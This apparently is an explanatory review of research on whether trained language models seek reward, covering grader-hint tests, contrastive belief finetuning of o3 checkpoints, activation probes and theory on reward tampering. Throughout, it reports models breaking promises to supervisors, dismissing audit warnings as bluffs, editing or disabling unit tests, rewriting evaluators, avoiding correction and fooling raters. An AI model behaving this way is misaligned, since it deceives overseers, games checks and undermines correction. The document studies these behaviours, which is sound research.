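*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very simple test. The model receives instructions to give an even number, but a stray field in the prompt hints that an odd number earns the reward. The researchers tested several versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, including two checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during a reinforcement learning run aimed purely at capability. Across different wordings of the instructions, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the o3 that OpenAI released after safety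 training.

A model might follow such a hint just because it stands out, so the researchers renamed the field. As training went on, the model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but it didn't follow the hint when the field described a cost or a loss. It was evidently responding to the hint's meaning. When the researchers encoded the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then gave the odd number.

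The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt warned, with increasing emphasis, that nobody wanted this and that it would count as misaligned. It also did so when the prompt said that auditors would check almost every response, or that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of those cases, the model reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

That reasoning exposes a weakness in the whole approach, because if a model doubts its prompt, its answer partly reflects a guess about who wrote the prompt and why. The researchers warn that one can't write "an odd number means you get shut down" and assume the model acts as though this were true.

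These tests can also understate how much a model follows its grader. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. If a model sides with the user because it thinks the real grader is looking for that, it is still following a grader, but the test would count it as loyal to the user.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

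In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and changing what the model believes before it sees any task. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

They do this with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all assume a false claim is true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. Afterwards the model tends to treat the claim as background knowledge, and the prompt contains nothing to suggest that the claim is made up.

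The claims are about trivial matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line expression (a list comprehension) or a longer for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether code should catch errors and carry on or stop at once. None of these choices is right or wrong, so their merits give a model little reason to change its habits.

In their first attempt, Højmark and colleagues gave a model documents about only one authority. The test failed on models they had trained to please a particular authority. One of these models was loyal to OpenAI's leadership, and its documents described a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the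 documents described, so they couldn't tell from the shift which authority a model served. Belief transfer can happen without any flaw in the training technique, since a helpful model might sensibly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The improved version puts the grader and a rival into open conflict:

1. Choose a feature f, such as list comprehensions, and its opposite, for-loops.
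2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants f and the rival wants the opposite.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses f.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the work, define the result as

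grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, rival doesn't) − rate of f (rival wants f, grader doesn't)

Suppose the rival is the community of users. A model that follows the grader might write comprehensions in 95% of tasks in one copy and 10% in the other, for a gap of +85 points. A model that follows users would reverse those rates, for a gap of −85. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time in both copies would have a gap of zero. Belief transfer can no longer explain a large positive gap, because the documents state outright that users want the opposite.

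The rival can be users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law, which is included because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, with equal amounts of text about both sides. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, never how AI models respond, because the model could otherwise imitate the AIs in them. Such imitation is one of Turner's innocent explanations for talk about reward.

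### Models with planted loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model serves, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they trained to serve a known authority. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tasks in which it could not satisfy users, the grader and the leadership all at once. They told it to serve one of the three, kept the runs in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that serving that authority appeared to be its own aim. Training on these runs produced three models, each serving a different authority.

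On short Python problems, the method identified all three models correctly, which a method that always picked the grader would not have done. When users were the rival, the grader-loyal model had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the user-loyal model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model itself. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank company policy above user requests. When the researchers asked the models directly, loyalty to users was the weakest of the three planted loyalties. More varied training also moved earlier versions towards users.

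This explanation is plausible but convenient, since the method gave the wrong sign in some of the few cases where anyone knew the right answer. On new tasks of the kind used in its training, the user-loyal model sided with the user in 72% of runs, about as often as the other two models sided with their own authorities. Its loyalty was real on those tasks but may not have carried over to others.

The method did detect that the user-loyal model had moved towards users, relative to the original model, on all four sets of tasks. Comparing versions of a model therefore seems safer than treating a positive gap as proof that a model prefers its grader. Hidden differences between the documents, such as one side being more believable, could bias any single gap, but they should affect two versions of a model about equally.

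### o3 over the course of training

For their main comparison, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, from early to late. They finetuned 36 models for each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these models on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these embed a small programming task in a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but for this measurement they looked only at the style of the code.

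The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three rival authorities. The gaps between those rivals, such as users and leadership, stayed small and changed much less. Allowing for sampling noise, the probability that the grader gap had grown was 1.000 to three decimal places for each rival.

That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because it covers only the noise from collecting a limited number of answers. It doesn't cover variation between finetuning runs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by up to six points, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. It also doesn't cover variation between reinforcement learning runs, and all the o3 evidence comes from a single run.

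The rise was also uneven. It was clear on the short Python problems but weak on a set of more realistic programming exercises. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, with a 17% chance that it grew. The researchers don't know why.

A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint might recall the documents more often while it works. Suppose a model favors the grader whenever it recalls them and otherwise follows its habits. Its grader gap would be 10 points if it recalled them in 10% of tasks and 40 points if it recalled them in 40%, even though it was no more likely to favor the grader when it did recall them. If it favors neither users nor leadership over the other, the gap between those two stays at zero however often it recalls the documents, so the flat lines for the other authorities don't rule this out.

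The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its written reasoning, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. They therefore recalculated the gaps using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for each rival. But on the ten tasks with a moral conflict, this filter kept at most about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and for each rival only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had any usable data. Better recall probably explains part of the rise. Some growth in grader-following remains the best explanation for the rest, though the amount of growth is quite uncertain.

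### A promise to a supervisor

Following a grader's preference about quotation marks is harmless. Højmark and colleagues next tested whether a model's honesty also depends on its grader. In their scenario, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but to get access to the tool it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The model can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

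One copy of each checkpoint learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then counted how many promises each copy broke.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
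| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column uses the scale that the paper prefers for its style results. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For the late checkpoint,

logit(0.87) − logit(0.09) = ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2

so the belief about the grader multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68. For the early checkpoint, the same calculation gives −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75, which multiplies the odds by about 2.

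Differences in percentage points can hide an effect near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 90% only to 93%. The paper smooths its rates by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, which prevents infinite values when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. With about 300 runs per condition, smoothing would only change the late checkpoint's gap from 4.21 to about 4.16.

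The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed this rate little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. The documents therefore revealed that an already dishonest model would behave honestly if it expected honesty to be rewarded. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because all of them mention honesty so often.

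The condition with an honest grader is more interesting for Turner's argument. There, the leadership wanted the task finished, but the grader rewarded keeping the promise. The late checkpoint usually kept the promise, sacrificing the task. Turner's reward optimizer would make much the same choice, putting reward ahead of the task. Honesty for its own sake can't explain this behavior, because the same checkpoint broke nearly nine in ten promises when it held the opposite belief about the grader.

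This result isn't enough to call the checkpoint a reward optimizer, because the documents described dilemmas very like this one. Showing that a model meets a definition that requires a reliable preference takes evidence from many kinds of task. The researchers did find the same pattern in another scenario, where a model has to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. The researchers didn't measure attempts to influence the reward signal itself in either scenario, so the results don't bear on Turner's forecast, which requires such attempts.

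In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission. It concluded that the grader runs unit tests and would fail the admission. It made the promise, noted in its reasoning that this was deception, and used the tool.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about the o3 that people used. They suggest that safety training starts from a model that may already be looking for what its grader rewards. If so, a reward for honesty could teach the model that graders currently reward honesty, without giving it any other reason to be honest. Developers couldn't distinguish that model from one with other reasons to be honest until it concluded that nobody was grading.

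### Models that had learned to cheat

If reward causes grader-following, training that rewards cheating should increase it. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks where editing the unit tests increased the reward, and both had learned to edit them. Højmark and colleagues ran their style test on these models and on the originals.

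Averaged over the three rivals, the shift towards the grader's preference on list comprehensions went from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This fits with an independent judgment by Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more readily. Kimi K2.5 may also have responded less because the documents described OpenAI's grader rather than one from Kimi's own developer.

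The invented documents never mentioned unit tests that a model could edit. A habit of editing such tests would not by itself lead a model to start writing comprehensions for a grader. So the cheating models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders, at least in short coding tasks.

An earlier experiment also found that a model's knowledge about a grader can lead to behaviour that was never rewarded. In a 2025 study on auditing models for hidden objectives, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model invented documents about the quirks of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model also exploited other quirks that it knew about only from the documents. Those particular actions had never been rewarded, so the model must have combined a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models with information about what they rate highly. However,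 the researchers had set out to create such a model, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

### Grader awareness inside the network

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's beliefs from what it does. Anthropic has looked for signs of such beliefs in its models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A monitor on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, so reading the model's reasoning would have missed them.

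Anthropic used linear probes to study Claude Fable 5. A linear probe scores a model's activations with a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the score distinguishes two kinds of text. Using the probes, Anthropic found that the model represents environments where it could exploit the grader differently from ones where it couldn't, and that the distinction sharpened during training.

Anthropic tested whether the model's representation of grader awareness affected its behaviour. While the model ran, Anthropic subtracted a multiple of the direction associated with grader awareness from its activations, a technique called steering. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training environments, so grader awareness helped to produce at least some of the behaviour that earned reward.

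Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports mostly superficial effects. Steering reduced certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no sharp rise in misaligned behaviour. Making the training environments look more like ordinary use also changed some of these habits but hardly reduced grader awareness, so something besides awareness must contribute to them.

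As Højmark and colleagues note, these findings concern awareness of a grader and don't measure reward-seeking directly. A student can know that an examiner will read an essay and still write what he believes. Steering shows more than a probe does, namely that awareness has an effect, but it doesn't show whether the model would act differently if it thought the grader's preferences had changed. The contrastive method tests that. However, the activation evidence comes from recent models and requires no invented beliefs.

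### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Many people who use these models every day find such results hard to reconcile with their own experience, and one of them published a long essay about the puzzle in 2026. The writer uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for real programming and reports that Sol doesn't cheat in that work. A model that treated every conversation as a test would keep looking for an answer key that doesn't exist, and nobody would pay for it. Yet Sol cheats heavily in METR's evaluations.

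The essay distinguishes two possible results of training with reward. One is reward-instilled reflexes, which are habits that earned reward in training and that the model repeats regardless of what it learns later. The other is flexible reward-pursuit, in which the model changes its behavior when it gets new information about what will earn reward.

The writer's example of a reflex is Fable's mannered prose, which probably developed because a judging model scored it highly. A user can convince Fable that the mannerisms put him off, and Fable can explain why, but it keeps using them. A model trying to please the user, or even a judge standing in for the user, would stop. But a model couldn't break into an unfamiliar company's systems by reflex, because each failed attempt requires a different next step. The writer therefore accepts that attacks like the one on Hugging Face involve flexible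 pursuit, and suggests that models pursue reward flexibly when a situation looks like a graded episode and mostly show reflexes elsewhere.

The experiments above can distinguish a reflex from flexible pursuit. A reflex produces the same behaviour whatever the model believes about its grader, so the gap between the two belief conditions should be zero. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs with one belief and 9% with the other. In the toy environment, the model followed hints in the prompt about a score but not about a cost. Both results are clear evidence of flexible pursuit.

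Fable's style looks more like a reflex, because it doesn't change in response to information that should change it. The steering result complicates this slightly, since subtracting grader awareness weakened some habits of style. Apparently a habit can depend on awareness of a grader without adapting to what the grader rewards.

A researcher who worked on the contrastive experiments objected to the essay. He said that plenty of people see models cheat in everyday coding, and that the writer gave too much weight to personal experience. He also questioned one of the essay's more hopeful claims, that skills from graded tasks carry over to ordinary work but cheating does not. The writer had seen a sign of this in Sol's skill at software design, which has no simple test. The researcher answered that developers probably do reward good design, using other models as judges. When the researcher asked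 what would convince him that models adapt to their beliefs about graders, the writer replied that he already believed they do, but only in some settings.

On that narrower claim, they disagree less than their tone suggests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they claim results only for the kind they tested. Their evaluations are short coding problems and staged dilemmas, which look a lot like tests. Anthropic found that Fable's grader-awareness representations are less active in deployment, which fits the essay's view.

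Other replies offered different explanations for the contrast. Test episodes tend to be long and unsupervised, while most everyday use consists of short turns with a person watching, so length and autonomy could matter more than any resemblance to a test. One user left a model working for hours to get several hundred tests to pass, and found that it had disabled 15 of them and hard-coded answers for another ten. Another reply suggested that models cheat as a last resort when a task exceeds their ability, which is common in evaluations but unusual in ordinary work.

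A larger version of the contrastive experiment could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give the two copies the same task as a scored exercise and as a request from a colleague, and separately vary how long the model works unsupervised. If the gap were 60 points for the scored exercise and 5 for the colleague's request, the essay's account would look right. If the gap depended mainly on time unsupervised, developers could expect trouble as people give models longer jobs, even if those jobs don't resemble a test. Longer tasks would make the experiment harder, because models recall the planted beliefs less reliably in complicated settings. A gap of zero could then mean that the model hadn't recalled those beliefs.

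One commenter doubted that reflex and pursuit are distinct categories. As training becomes more varied, a reflex has to respond to more features of the situation, and a sufficiently responsive reflex is hard to tell from pursuit. This objection is fair, and it is a reason to report the size of the gap and the situations where it appears without insisting on either label.

### As an end or as a means

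Even a large gap can't show why a model wants its grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake will write single quotes if the grader prefers them. A model with some other goal will also write them if it wants to avoid retraining, because a good score is the best way to do that. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both motivations. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model of selection, the two are equally fit, so there is no reason to expect training to produce only one of them.

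The distinction is important for safety because a model that only wants a high score in the current episode has no obvious use for a long-term plan against its developers. When OpenAI's late o3 checkpoint was found to reason so much about reward, people often called it "just" a seeker of reward within the episode and worried less. One contributor to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* replied that nobody can tell what kind of model it is.

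A commenter argued that the toy environment offers some evidence. A schemer that cared about its long-term influence would be foolish to give an odd number against explicit instructions, since this would reveal its misalignment for a trivial prize, and developers could easily train the behavior out. A model that gives the odd number anyway probably cares about reward now. The reply was that being caught does a schemer very little harm. Developers have released models they knew were reward hackers, and a schemer might correctly expect that one wrong number won't lead to retraining that would remove its real goal. It might also have learned to seek reward almost automatically during training, where doing so nearly always worked.

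The commenter is probably right that the behaviour makes a careful schemer less likely, but the researcher who replied is right that it doesn't rule out a careless one. He doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, mainly because it wasn't capable enough. He worries that people will take reward-seeking in a toy test as reassurance about later models in higher-stakes situations.

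Offering a model high reward for exposing itself, as described earlier, might separate the motives, but only if the model believes the offer. The late checkpoint responded to almost any question touching on reward with long speculation about the question's real purpose, including what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. Planting the offer as background knowledge might help, but Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn to recognise planted beliefs too.

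## Whether a trained model would seize its own reward signal

A model can do everything its grader rewards without interfering with the process that produces its score. The prediction that a capable enough system would take over that process came from mathematical models of ideal agents, before today's language models existed.

### Agents that choose by predicted reward

The best known of these is AIXI, the theoretical planner that Turner excludes from his argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) imagines that AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI takes whatever action it predicts will bring the most reward, and controlling the button brings more reward than working out what the programmers want.

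Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum. Their agent chooses the action a with the highest

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r

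where B(s|a) is its belief that the action leads to state s, B(r|s) is its belief that it will then observe reward r, and the sum covers all states and rewards. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning by playing on, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If altering the sensors forfeits the game but works 90% of the time, that is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent goes for the sensors. Everitt and Hutter contrast it with a utility agent, which values the state of the board and ignores the reading. For that agent, the forfeit is worth −1 and it plays chess.

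*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an agent that must work out what its rewards are for. If people reward it when a room is clean, it may conclude that its goal is to have the room clean or that its goal is to have the reward sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, and an agent that takes it seriously has a reason to interfere with how the reward is delivered.

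### What the conclusion assumes

These arguments mostly assume that the agent pursues reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which demonstrates such agents in software, calls wireheading rational "almost by definition", but only for an agent that wishes to maximize reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. They say they set aside the question Turner raises, which is what goal a trained network acquires, so their results can't settle it.

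Language models trained by policy gradient aren't built to choose actions by predicted reward, but they may learn to do something similar, as the late o3 checkpoint did on some tasks. The conclusion also requires that the system can reach the reward signal, can predict what tampering would do, and stands to gain within the period its goals cover. Language models meet some of these conditions better than others. They have a lot of information about graders, and some coding environments let them edit the tests, but the reward value used to update them is usually stored on a machine they can't write to. A model whose goals cover only the current episode also gains nothing from years of control. Cohen later wrote in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the 2022 paper's conclusion follows from six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans over the long term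 in an unknown environment.

Greater intelligence is not by itself a reason to expect a trained model to seize its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into results about ideal agents, but they expect real agents to approach the ideal as they grow more intelligent. This gives us reason to expect better reasoning, but not any particular goal. For example, the utility agent reasons as well as the reward-maximizing agent but still plays chess.

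*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests that a model with no chance to tamper with its reward during training may still form the goal of doing so afterwards, if it reasons about the possibility and comes to see its past rewards as the output of a mechanism it could control. The paper compares this to training a bear cub with fish, which may stop working once the adult grizzly realizes it is strong enough to take them. This comparison assumes that the model wants reward, as the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, but it is disputed whether training makes a network want reward at all.

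### The reward button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Suppose the robot learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Turner argues that it would have no reason to, because training has strengthened its concern with trash, and pressing the button wouldn't serve that concern. Pressing the button would also strengthen the decision to press it. A robot that understood this would expect to end up caring about the button and leaving trash on the floor, so it would keep away. Turner suspects that people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. People who care about their dogs, for example, don't want to stop caring about them.

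Everitt and colleagues had already analysed an agent like this. An ordinary reward maximizer adds up the rewards from whichever reward function is in force at each future moment. Their modified agent judges the whole future by the function it has now:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ is the reward function in force then, and Θₖ is the present one. Suppose the agent also realises that a changed reward function would change its later actions. Then, if the reward function has no direct effect on the world, carries no information about it, and scores only states of the world, the agent's only possible motive for influencing the function is to preserve it. That is Turner's conclusion, proved for an agent that already has a fixed goal and plans well.

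The same agent may also avoid being corrected. In their example, it moves around a grid of rocks and diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent walks past. The agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. Turner's robot would have the same reason to avoid a trainer who wanted to change its goals. Quintin Pope, quoted in Turner's essay, points out that such an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone using it to change its values. So a system that seized its reward signal might want the reward, or it might want to avoid ever receiving it so that its values stay the same.

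### A button pressed by accident

A system can't use foresight to avoid the button if it presses it before understanding what it does. Suppose the robot puts the trash in the bin with probability 0.99 for a reward of 1 and presses the button with probability 0.01 for a reward of 10, and the step size is 0.1. Under the softmax update from Turner's side of the argument, one press raises the button's probability to about 7%, a second to 32% and a third to 65%, ignoring the small decreases when the robot bins trash between presses. This can happen without the robot thinking about reward.

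Turner accepted the point. He would keep the button away from the AI until it could model the effects of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Matthew Gray expected that a system that once tried hard for reward would probably get hooked. He added that avoiding heroin because others have warned you about it isn't a strategy that works for a superintelligence. Turner thought the warning was good advice for an AI with almost any values.

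Pretraining could in principle let a language model foresee the change that Turner describes, but it could also let the model think of the button much sooner than a robot that learns from scratch would. Foresight helps only if the model already has goals that it would rather keep.

Wei Dai, another commenter, sketched how curiosity might lead a system to pursue its own reward. If the system receives its reward as an input, it may notice that the reward follows its behaviour and wonder whether to try to raise it. If it decides not to, a slight change towards trying would earn more reward, so training might make that change. Pope's objection about untried behaviour was a response to this proposal. Also, a language model doesn't normally receive its reward as an input.

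### People and drugs

The evidence from humans and rats is more mixed than Turner's dog example. One commenter replied that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs, and some become addicts. Rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the lever and forgot to eat. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That choice is close to the one that defines his reward optimizer, though he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward in the brain.

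The fact that most people avoid hard drugs is weak evidence that they aren't trying to maximize pleasure. Drugs ruin health and careers, so someone who wanted only the most pleasure over a lifetime would also have good reason to avoid them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a drug without those costs. For a model in a sandbox, editing the score may be like taking such a drug.

Steven Byrnes thinks a drug addict is the right comparison for one kind of AI system. In *Reward button alignment*, he argues that if programmers wired a brain-like AI's reward to a physical button, the AI would generally end up wanting them to press the button. A reader objected that addicts often wish they could stop. Byrnes's answer is to remove the AI's other drives first, because an addict's other drives compete with the drug. He limits the claim to brain-like systems that learn a model of the world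 and plan with it.

### Editing the reward function

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is now mostly of historical interest. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of environments that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. It could echo a user's political views, then flatter users, then alter a checklist that recorded whether it had done its work. Finally, they tested the model in an environment where it could edit the code that computed its reward. They never trained it there, so any editing had to come from what it had learned in the earlier environments.

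Turner counts 8 edits in about 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary lists 45 in 32,768, including 7 in which the model also tried to hide the change. By either count, the model tampered in well under 1% of trials.

Turner reads this as a success for his 2022 essay, because the model almost always left the reward function alone even though it was obviously broken and Anthropic had nudged the model towards tampering step by step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the same study as evidence that frontier AIs can already carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. Turner had questioned Bengio about the general issue after a talk, and they continued to disagree.

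The two readings are compatible, because Turner is discussing what the model usually does and Bengio's paper is about what it can do. The count is good evidence that this model was not strongly motivated by reward. It is weaker evidence about what further training would produce, since nobody rewarded the edits. The toy calculation for grader-following gives a rough idea of what could happen if they were rewarded. Suppose tampering earned a reward in half of all episodes where honest work earned none. A policy that tampered in 8 of 33,000 episodes would then need about 8,300 average updates to tamper in one episode in two, and one that started at 45 in 32,768 would need about 1,500.

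### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have rewarded the tampering itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and that grade was its reward. In another, the model graded itself but an external measure set the reward. In a control condition, it gave no grade.

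The paper first proves that a perfect reward maximizer would inflate its grades. Claiming full marks always earns 1, the maximum reward per step, while honest grading earns at most r_task, which is less than 1. Later rewards can't make up the difference, so claiming full marks is ahead by at least 1 − r_task whatever the discount factor.

The trained models behaved similarly. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. On average, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do the task.

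Part of the gap on summaries isn't caused by reward, since models whose grades didn't count still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. ROUGE, the accuracy measure, also gives a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the reference summary. The reward accounts for roughly the remaining 0.37.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, but the result doesn't show that the models wanted reward. The quality of the answer had no direct effect on the reward, and every high grade a model gave made later high grades more likely. A habit of writing "1.0" is enough to explain the result, just as a habit of circling is enough to explain the boat's behavior.

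*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a coding model write access to its evaluator during reinforcement learning. The model rewrites the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. This is a clear case of reward tampering, though the researchers built the set-up to produce it. Both studies support the reply about the accidental button. If a model can reach the signal during training and tampering increases its reward, training can teach it to tamper. Neither study shows whether a model without that experience would look for the signal.

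### Turner's forecast

Turner's 2025 forecast would be wrong if ordinary training produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal. He would accept a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication as evidence.

The results above are not enough to show that a trained model would seize its own reward signal. Denison's model tampered far too rarely. Africa and Ting trained their models by an ordinary method, and the models learned to manipulate the signal, but only on three narrow tasks and without a clear choice between getting reward and doing the task. The model in *From Rebound to Remedy* rewrote tests in a coding environment designed for the purpose, not across varied tasks.

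A positive result would refute Turner's empirical claim that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly optimize the reward signal. It wouldn't refute his claim that reward isn't an agent's goal by definition, because finding the goal would still have required an experiment. It also wouldn't prove that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model that tampered with its reward to protect some other goal from retraining could meet the same criteria.

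A model that seized its reward signal could also be imitating stories about AIs that crave reward, so Turner made a second prediction. It fails only if the first fails and researchers also rule out imitation in one of three ways. They could reproduce the result in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persists after removing stereotypes about misbehaving AIs, or show convincingly that reinforcement learning alone caused it.

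If nobody ever publishes such a result, that would be weaker evidence for Turner's view than it seems, because developers try to keep models away from the reward signal. A model that can't reach the signal has little chance to tamper with it, even if it would do so given access.

### When there is no reward to seize

Most people encounter these models in deployment, where the argument may seem pointless. Byrnes writes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that "there's no RL reward at all in deployment", apart from possible exceptions such as occasional A/B tests and thumbs-up ratings. A model that cheats in deployment therefore can't literally seize its reward.

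Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps updating from its work, would change this. Everitt and colleagues analyzed that setting because the agent acts in the same world that computes its reward. In a story from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, an automated system administrator keeps learning on the job. While monitoring a suspicious process, it finds a variable that tracks its reward perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the whole computer so nobody can lower it.

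An ordinary policy gradient method could teach the system to change the variable once it had done so by chance. But to encrypt the computer, the system would have to anticipate that someone will intervene and care about the reward it would lose, as the formal agents do.

Chance also matters more at the scale of deployment. A model that tampered in 8 of every 33,000 tasks would do so about 24 times a day if it handled 100,000 tasks daily. If it kept learning during deployment, each success could make the next more likely.

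If the reward came from users or paid raters, tampering might not look like an attack on a computer. In her *Appendices*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a model that edits a database so that a thumbs-down counts as a thumbs-up, or that writes what looks like a routine instruction telling raters to enter a thumbs-up as an attention check. She is unsure whether, or how often, a model would do this. Developers could block the database edit by storing the ratings where the model can't write to them, but that wouldn't stop the fake instruction, which fools the raters.

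## What learners take from each wording, and what to say instead

No published study seems to have tested whether the phrase "agents maximize reward" changes what students predict about trained systems. Both sides of the argument have relied on personal testimony, and the most similar experiments measured something else.

In the closest study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people with no AI training a program playing a simple strategy game. Some also saw bars showing the score the program predicted for each possible move. Afterwards, everyone described how the program made decisions. Of the 46 who wrote that its objective was to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. If the groups were about equal in size, that is nearly 60% of those who saw the bars and about 16% of the rest.

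So an explanation can strongly affect whether people call a system a maximizer. In this case they were right to, because the program chose moves by comparing predicted scores, and the researchers gave them credit for it. A network trained by policy gradient doesn't necessarily choose actions that way. The researchers also didn't ask what the program would do if the scoring changed, which would have tested whether people held the aim reading.

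*ARtonomous* (2022) describes a lesson in which 15 middle-school students trained a virtual robot. Fourteen later described an agent that learns from rewards, penalties or experience. This is close to "reward shapes the policy", but a student can believe that a robot learns from rewards and also that it wants them. Four students mentioned their own learning as an example of reinforcement learning, a comparison that may encourage the second belief because students often want rewards.

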